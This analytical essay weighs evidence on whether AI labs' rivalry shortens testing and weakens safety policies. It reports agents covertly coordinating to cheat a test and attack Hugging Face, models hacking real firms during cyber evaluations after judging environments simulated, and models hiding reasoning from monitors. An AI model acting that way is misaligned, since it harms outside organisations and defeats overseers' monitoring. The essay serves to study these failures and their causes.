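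The New York effect was small, and a study of Chile suggests why. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data from 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When the government let in another firm, the overall pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate for emissions alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so they turned away half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began rising at least six months before the new firm opened, apparently because existing firms were building a reputation for easy passes.

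Most of this damage came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several firms, they also found almost no effect. Similarly, in Gan's model of AI labs, a third lab adds far more risk than a fourth. If the AI industry works like this, comparing it today with the recent past, when it had slightly fewer competitors, would miss most of the harm.

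One result of the Chilean study favours competition, or at least doesn't count against it. Stations became more lenient about safety faults as well as emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no evidence that accidents increased, while air pollution rose by about 20%. They suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Accidents have many other causes, which could hide a small effect. Still, the difference is what one would expect if competition does most harm where the customer doesn't suffer the consequences. Drivers have much more reason to fix bad brakes than a dirty exhaust. Similarly, a company that uses a coding agent will notice if the agent deletes files, but may never learn that the same model helped a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

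### Testing time

The most common complaint about AI developers is that they test for less time than they used to. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025, The Decoder cited reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. One of them, from the Financial Times, said some testers now had days, compared with months for GPT-4.

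This comparison is close to ideal because it looks at the same company at two different times. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before anyone else sold a comparable product, and by 2025 it had several close competitors.

But OpenAI's methods had changed too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. It kept slower examinations by experts to check that those tests measured the right things. Automated tests and smaller updates could each shorten testing without making it worse, because a computer can repeat in hours a test that once took people weeks, and a small update to a familiar model needs less study than a new model. These changes are still connected to competition, though, since rivals' launches are one reason to release updates so often.

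Several short tests can't always replace a long one. Suppose a developer used to release two models a year and test each for 12 weeks, and now releases six and tests each for four. It still spends 24 weeks a year on testing. But if testers need six weeks to discover how to draw out a dangerous ability, they would find it before release with 12 weeks of testing but not with four. Automation solves this only if it speeds up that discovery.

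Anthropic reported that by early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them did not prove that the risk was high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Outside evaluators also struggle to keep up with new releases. During METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research pace in the autumn of 2026, the company released a new Fable model.

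Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in its change log that the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six in October 2024. The shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. A company without rivals might have made the same change for the same reason.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its most thorough safety assessment, every three to six months, which looks like a long interval given how quickly it releases models. Since July 2026, a report may leave out the 30 days before its publication. Anthropic put three Fable models on general sale between June and November, so a single Risk Report could have had to cover all of them. Anthropic relies on system cards, the less thorough safety reports that accompany new models, to fill the gaps.

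The public evidence supports the claim that testers have less time per model, at least at OpenAI. The evidence that they find fewer dangers as a result is much weaker. A better measure than testing time would be the number of serious faults found only after release, adjusted for how capable and widely used each model is.

### Late and missing safety reports

A company in a hurry may also release a model before writing up its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's first safety information about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier release, which leaves the company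 to decide which releases count as frontier.

Smaller and more frequent releases explain some of these gaps, since a separate report on a minor variant might tell readers little new. That explanation is less convincing for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were their makers' most capable models. Even so, a late report proves only that the company released the model before the paperwork was ready, and it may still have finished the tests on time.

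Companies have since gained a legal reason to publish. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices meet California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. A leading developer that skipped a report today could face legal trouble as well as criticism, so the lapses of 2025 don't reliably predict what companies would do now.

Companies still disclose little where the law is less specific. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that escapes from its test environment. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI came first with only three points out of five, Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan. Legal risk, as well as rivalry, may discourage disclosure. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific promise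 can face a claim of deceptive marketing.

Competition has a clearer effect on what outsiders are allowed to see. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping rivals, and a company with no competitors would have had much less to redact. Anthropic has also narrowed access inside the company. Until July 2026, it had to show its complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it has to show them to at least 200 employees, and staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth as reasons for the change. The same revision requires it to disclose when it has redacted a public report.

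### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies provide more direct evidence, because some of them set out how a company's actions will depend on whether its rivals are careful.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for dangers such as its models helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

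If OpenAI applied these conditions strictly, they would prevent it from lowering its safeguards to the level of a careless competitor's. But OpenAI itself judges whether each condition is met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, praises the new version as clearer than the old one but considers it a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

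Other parts of the revision had no obvious connection to competition. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlighted that OpenAI had removed mass manipulation and disinformation from its list of critical risks. OpenAI moved them to its product usage rules because it wanted the framework to cover only severe, measurable dangers that would be sudden or irreversible. Critics can fairly call that a weaker policy, but a company with no competitors could have made the same change for the same reason.

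Anthropic's policy ties its promises more closely to what others do. In February 2026, the company replaced its commitment to pause with several conditional commitments. Some apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up is close to that doubling.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
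|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
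| Competitors are close and their safeguards are weak | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first and last rows differ mainly in whether Anthropic has close competitors, and only the first includes a promise to delay. The policy therefore comes as close as any document could to stating how competition affects the company's plans. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous.

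Anthropic's main reason for the revision was that careless developers would set the pace if a responsible one paused alone, but the company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The policy therefore shows what Anthropic expects to do under pressure, not which safeguards it has already given up.

Anthropic gave other reasons too, some of which would have applied even to a company without rivals. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger level, but the results were often ambiguous. Some of the security it had envisaged for later models may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that defences against the most capable state hackers were "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic also complained of a political climate hostile to regulation.

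Even these reasons depend partly on competition. A developer with no rivals could pause until it met a security standard and lose only time, but one with rivals close behind would also lose its lead. Williams and Freund also fault the old policy for giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a danger level, since doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company may now report its risks more honestly while promising less about them.

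### Models that companies held back

Despite competition, developers don't release every model as soon as it works. The clearest case of 2026 involved OpenAI, which had the worse reputation for haste.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and many research jobs had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also put more computing power into studying how its models reason and act. On 1 September it announced that Astra would soon go on general release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited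 at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

OpenAI slowed down although its main rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that four days before OpenAI described these pauses, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. In most of the race models, a company has more to lose by holding back when a rival presses on.

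Other pressures may have outweighed that disadvantage. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the incident had led to a broader change of thinking at the leading developers. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had also left, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI-safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If he is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious.

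The delay lasted weeks rather than months. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, still thought it was a good sign. She believed developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI did. Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the company.

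Anthropic held its Mythos models back for longer, giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 and putting no model of that class on general sale until June. A review by Epoch AI that month found that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore real, though perhaps smaller than the first reports suggested. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, and a company that can't fully serve its existing customers loses less by keeping another model off the market. According to Amodei, the wait was still expensive.

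The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The loss was modest, because the previous model had scored only 33% and few customers choose a model for its hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison that December. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and users can remove filters from a downloaded model, so leaving the material out of training was one of the few precautions likely to keep working after release. Moonshot took it even though rivals' models could have outscored its own on the same test.

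A company can still benefit from a model it keeps private. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to sell. It gave up some possible revenue but could still use the model to build the next one, so the decision is weak evidence of whether it is willing to slow down.

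The same doubt applies to a larger group of unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had proved difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

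Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An insider quoted by Fortune (2026) similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Insiders know far more about the models than outsiders do, so their alarm should count as evidence of danger. It is weaker evidence about what competition has done so far, because the employees were worried about a choice that executives might make, and the companies were still holding the models back.

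Both companies answered that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could delay its releases. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could improve security. This is more significant than a late launch because it also delays the company's own use of the model. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

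### Whether the market rewards alignment

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) accepts that developers are racing but argues that the race has made their models better behaved. He also argues that the pressure to release new models gives companies a powerful incentive to build better tools for aligning them, which means getting them to act as intended.

His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent holds long, realistic conversations with the model being tested to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and a separate model scores the results. Over 2025, the scores showed misbehaviour falling substantially in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as those models became more capable, but not in models from xAI.

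The trend is encouraging, but competition may not have caused it. Better methods might have produced the same improvement at a developer with no rivals. xAI faced the same competitors and customers as the others, so competition was evidently not enough. Some companies may have made more progress because they care more about alignment or have better researchers.

The scores may also overstate how well the models behave. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, welcoming Petri because it gives researchers a number to "hill-climb on", meaning they can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. This is useful, but it can improve the score more than the behaviour, especially if models recognise when they are being tested. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or offered a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring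 them. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

His argument is most persuasive for faults that customers notice. A business will pay for an agent that follows instructions and doesn't lie about having finished a job, so rivals have to compete on those qualities. Tsoy's model of travel agencies' chatbots gives a similar result. The Chilean drivers also seem to have looked after their own safety when the inspectors didn't. None of this gives companies much reason to prevent harm to strangers. Anthropic's biology filters, for instance, protect strangers but annoy many of the company's customers.

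Some customers do reward a company's restraint on behalf of others, at least when they hear about it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart over the next few days. The refusal was national news, whereas few customers learn how many weeks a company spent testing a model, so the surge in downloads is little evidence of whether they would reward a longer test.

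## Whether haste is more dangerous with agents than with chatbots

A person can read a chatbot's answer and reject it before acting on it. People do act on bad advice, so chatbots can also do harm, but an agent's mistake has often taken effect before anyone reads about it. During a test in 2026, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The site's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already downloaded and run it.

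A harness that asks permission before every risky step would prevent much of this, but customers buy agents partly to avoid approving every step. If an agent will work alone, its developer has to find its faults beforehand, which takes longer than it does with a chatbot.

### What a short test misses

Some faults appear only late in a task. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to use forbidden methods on harder tasks and after working on a task for longer. A tester who stopped every run after an hour would have seen better behaviour.

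Agents can also behave differently in groups. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but went ahead after another posted "GO". Even long tests would not reveal this behaviour if they ran agents one at a time.

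Testing can be dangerous too. A chatbot's reply stays on the tester's screen, but an agent has tools, and testers switch off some of its safeguards to measure what it could do if misused. People outside the test then depend on the test environment to contain it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to break out under close supervision, check that each task has a solution, and monitor the runs as they happen. Testers can skip most of this work with a chatbot.

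### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the real failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough runs without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/*p* runs when *p* is small. The table shows how long this takes if the developer can do 500 runs at once.

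| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | One-minute replies | 20-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 minutes | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 hour | 50 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 hours | 500 days |

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is not especially low for a popular product. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would fail ten times a day. But 500 days of testing is far longer than the leading developers now wait between models. If one run fails, testers need about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If they fix the fault by retraining, then strictly speaking they have to start again, because they now have a different model.

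The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions can easily fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of finding no break-ins. But four of the six runs were of the same exercise against the same company, so they were hardly independent. The rate also depended on how many test environments had an internet connection left open by mistake, so it is a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere.

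Each test run for faults that arise only in groups has to include the whole group. OpenAI's July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which worked for several days, and no developer could repeat that 3,000 times.

With more chips, testers could do 5,000 runs at a time and cut the 500 days to 50. They can also start each run at a dangerous moment instead of waiting for one to arise. If an agent meets an impossible task once in every 100 jobs, and fails only on those, testers can give it nothing but impossible tasks. They would need to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on those tasks, which takes five days even without the extra chips. This works only for dangers that the testers have thought of. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, which is roughly what they faced.

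A second safeguard helps in the same way. If a monitor stops 99 of every 100 failures, a model that fails once in 1,000 runs does harm only once in 100,000. This calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's failures. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

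### Agents that think they are in a test

Longer testing helps less if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever the newer models did serious harm, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. This is close to the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave well under observation and badly afterwards.

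The models were right that their surroundings were simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret, because they might behave better in a real setting. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated during the original incident, when it was on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Developers therefore need more tests and more realistic ones, but realistic tests take longer to build and do more damage if they leak.

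### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 incidents happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them was supposed to have internet access.

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from the AI-safety group Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They reached Hugging Face's production servers and took some private data.

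The agents were trying to cheat, and many had little alternative except giving up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had already found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers, but they attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scorer would check their method.

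OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same test, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down an internal service that the agents had taken over. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

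OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames training that had rewarded cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also blames the company for leaving its usual safeguards out of the test and responding poorly to early signs. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

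OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor as a cause. The outside investigators don't either, but they could hardly have found time pressure if there was any, because their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents. Those questions didn't cover the company's safeguards or its own investigation.

The leaders handling the response may have felt no pressure to restart after two days, though the restart looks hurried. Staff had repaired the fault they knew about, and the leaders didn't realise that the agents had been communicating, so they may simply have thought the problem was over. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI disclosed essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning, the evidence that would settle the question. Whatever their reasons, another week spent finding out what the agents had been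 doing might have brought the May observations to the right people.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside company, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did.

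Mythos 5 published the malicious package and used a password or similar credential it had collected from a security company to enter that company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

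In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with its testing partner and considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer study, it withdrew that view and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about possible harm. Anthropic said it had relied too much on the models' own statements in its first analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Haste made the explanation worse, but it also let Anthropic warn the affected organisations and other developers sooner.

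The July account doesn't mention time pressure. Anthropic came closer to doing so on 31 August, when it described how it produces training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. By the spring of 2026 it was making them "faster than our systems could vet them". A faulty environment can teach a model that cheating works. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It hypothesizes that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

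This has some support from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty environments, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. So faulty training can produce this sort of behaviour. It is less clear whether it did so in the real incidents, because Anthropic found no single cause when it investigated the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms of that reasoning had not become more common as training went on.

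The open internet connection is weaker evidence about speed, because checking a connection before a test is a small job that a company in no hurry could also forget.

### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company. Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner, called the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). One supplier's mistake had therefore exposed outsiders to two developers' models. Meta's statement doesn't mention time pressure either, though the company told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. The Office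 of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that such misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

Google's turn came in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies during tests.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not name competition as a cause when they explained the break-ins, although Amodei has since used the incidents to argue for a slower pace. Companies have little reason to admit that they were rushing, particularly to customers and regulators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases. Those researchers will learn much less about the hurry than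 about the agents unless they can also ask why staff restarted a test or skipped a check.

### What agent developers disclose

Customers usually know even less about how a developer tested its agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. For 25 of them, the developers published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 they gave no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that could do the most without supervision, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

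A developer that publishes nothing may still have tested thoroughly. It might also think it has little to add, because many agents run on models whose makers publish long safety reports. But OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident that its commercial harness and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. If the harness can make that much difference, customers learn little about the agent from a report on the model alone.

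### The case for releasing early

Some people argue that the difficulty of testing is instead a reason to release agents early. If a laboratory can't reproduce real use, they say, a developer should release an agent to a limited group while it is still too weak for its mistakes to do much harm, and fix the faults that appear. They argue that a company that waits for a much more capable agent will discover the same faults when they can do more damage.

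The testing arithmetic supports this up to a point. If 1,000 customers each give an agent ten long tasks a day, it completes 300,000 tasks in 30 days, enough for a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. The laboratory in the table needed 500 days for the same number. The customers' tasks are also real, so the developer doesn't have to guess how people will use the agent.

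On average, though, that fault would occur three times during the month, and it would affect customers or strangers instead of a simulation. That may be acceptable if the agent deletes files that have a backup, but not if it breaks into a hospital's network. A limited release therefore suits an agent that has few permissions, whose errors users can reverse, and which its developer can switch off. A developer can't switch off an agent if it has published the model's weights.

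Somebody also has to notice the fault. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had the complete record. Anthropic would have learned nothing about these faults from early release unless it was reading the logs.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the attack on his company that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender needs broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Openness did help in this case, since Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published a report about the model. But OpenAI could publish that report without releasing the model itself.

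With agents, the danger begins when a developer first gives a capable model tools, which may happen months before launch, or to a model that never launches. A later release date wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was never going on sale.

The incidents taught lessons without doing much damage, and OpenAI called its own a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed, but added in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one. Learning from early mistakes works only while agents are weak enough for people to notice the mistakes, stop the agents and repair the damage.

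## What would let a company slow down without losing to its rivals

Several heads of AI companies say they would slow down if their competitors did. That helps only if the competitors believe them. A commitment is credible if the company will keep it even when breaking it would give it an advantage, for instance because a law would punish the breach. Anthropic's old promise to pause did not meet this standard, because the company could withdraw it by rewriting its policy.

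Three questions help compare the available arrangements. The first is whom they bind, because a limit on careful companies alone lets careless ones set the pace. The second is whether outsiders can check compliance. The third is whether the arrangement limits speed or only requires certain safety practices, which a company can follow while still racing.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Can outsiders check? | Does it limit speed? |
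|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Anthropic | Probably, through evaluators on site | Yes, by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a rival close to success | OpenAI | Hardly | Yes, if OpenAI ever acts on it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, apart from redactions | No |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Through each company's own auditor | No |
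| State laws | Large developers | Partly, through required reports and audits | No |
| A legal limit on pace | Every developer the law covers | Depends on what it measures | Yes |

### What one company can promise

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later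 ones.

Anthropic can end both measures whenever it likes. OpenAI has made a similar sacrifice. It says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, and that the ground it lost to rivals as a result is a reason to have common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

It is hard to tell from investors' reactions how expensive such delays are. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in September after the leading developers called for a slowdown. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. They had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise may have had other causes.

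OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests that this might typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If rivals believed this promise, it could help more than a short delay would. In Armstrong's model, the danger is lower when a team would be content to see another succeed, and a company that expected to join the winner would have little reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. A rival could also exaggerate its progress to get help. Several founders started their companies because they distrusted the people running another one, so they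 would probably be slow to decide that a competitor deserved help.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for other developers.

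Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

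Redaction can matter a great deal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of the company's research pace. Delay can matter too. If an evaluator found in March that a company had secretly resumed training but didn't publish until June, rivals that had kept the agreement would have lost three months. The companies could reduce this problem by letting evaluators answer a few agreed questions immediately, such as whether a large training run has begun, while holding back the technical details.

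Evaluators make it possible for rivals to trust a later agreement on speed, though they don't slow a company down by themselves. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any such commitment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, hidden AI models are dangerous because a firm has time to race before its rival finds out. Evaluators on site would shorten that time.

### The White House Accord

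The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, covers more companies but commits them to less. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

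The one-page document calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
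4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the Accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different examinations. It also has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The signers seem to have understood it differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is compatible with Amodei's view, since it suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

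Nothing in the Accord limits speed, so Gan expects the race to continue under it. The Accord could still catch some failures like those of 2026. A board committee with its own sources might have asked why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after two days. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the Accord, the people responsible for hearing such warnings would still work for the company or sit on its board.

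### State laws

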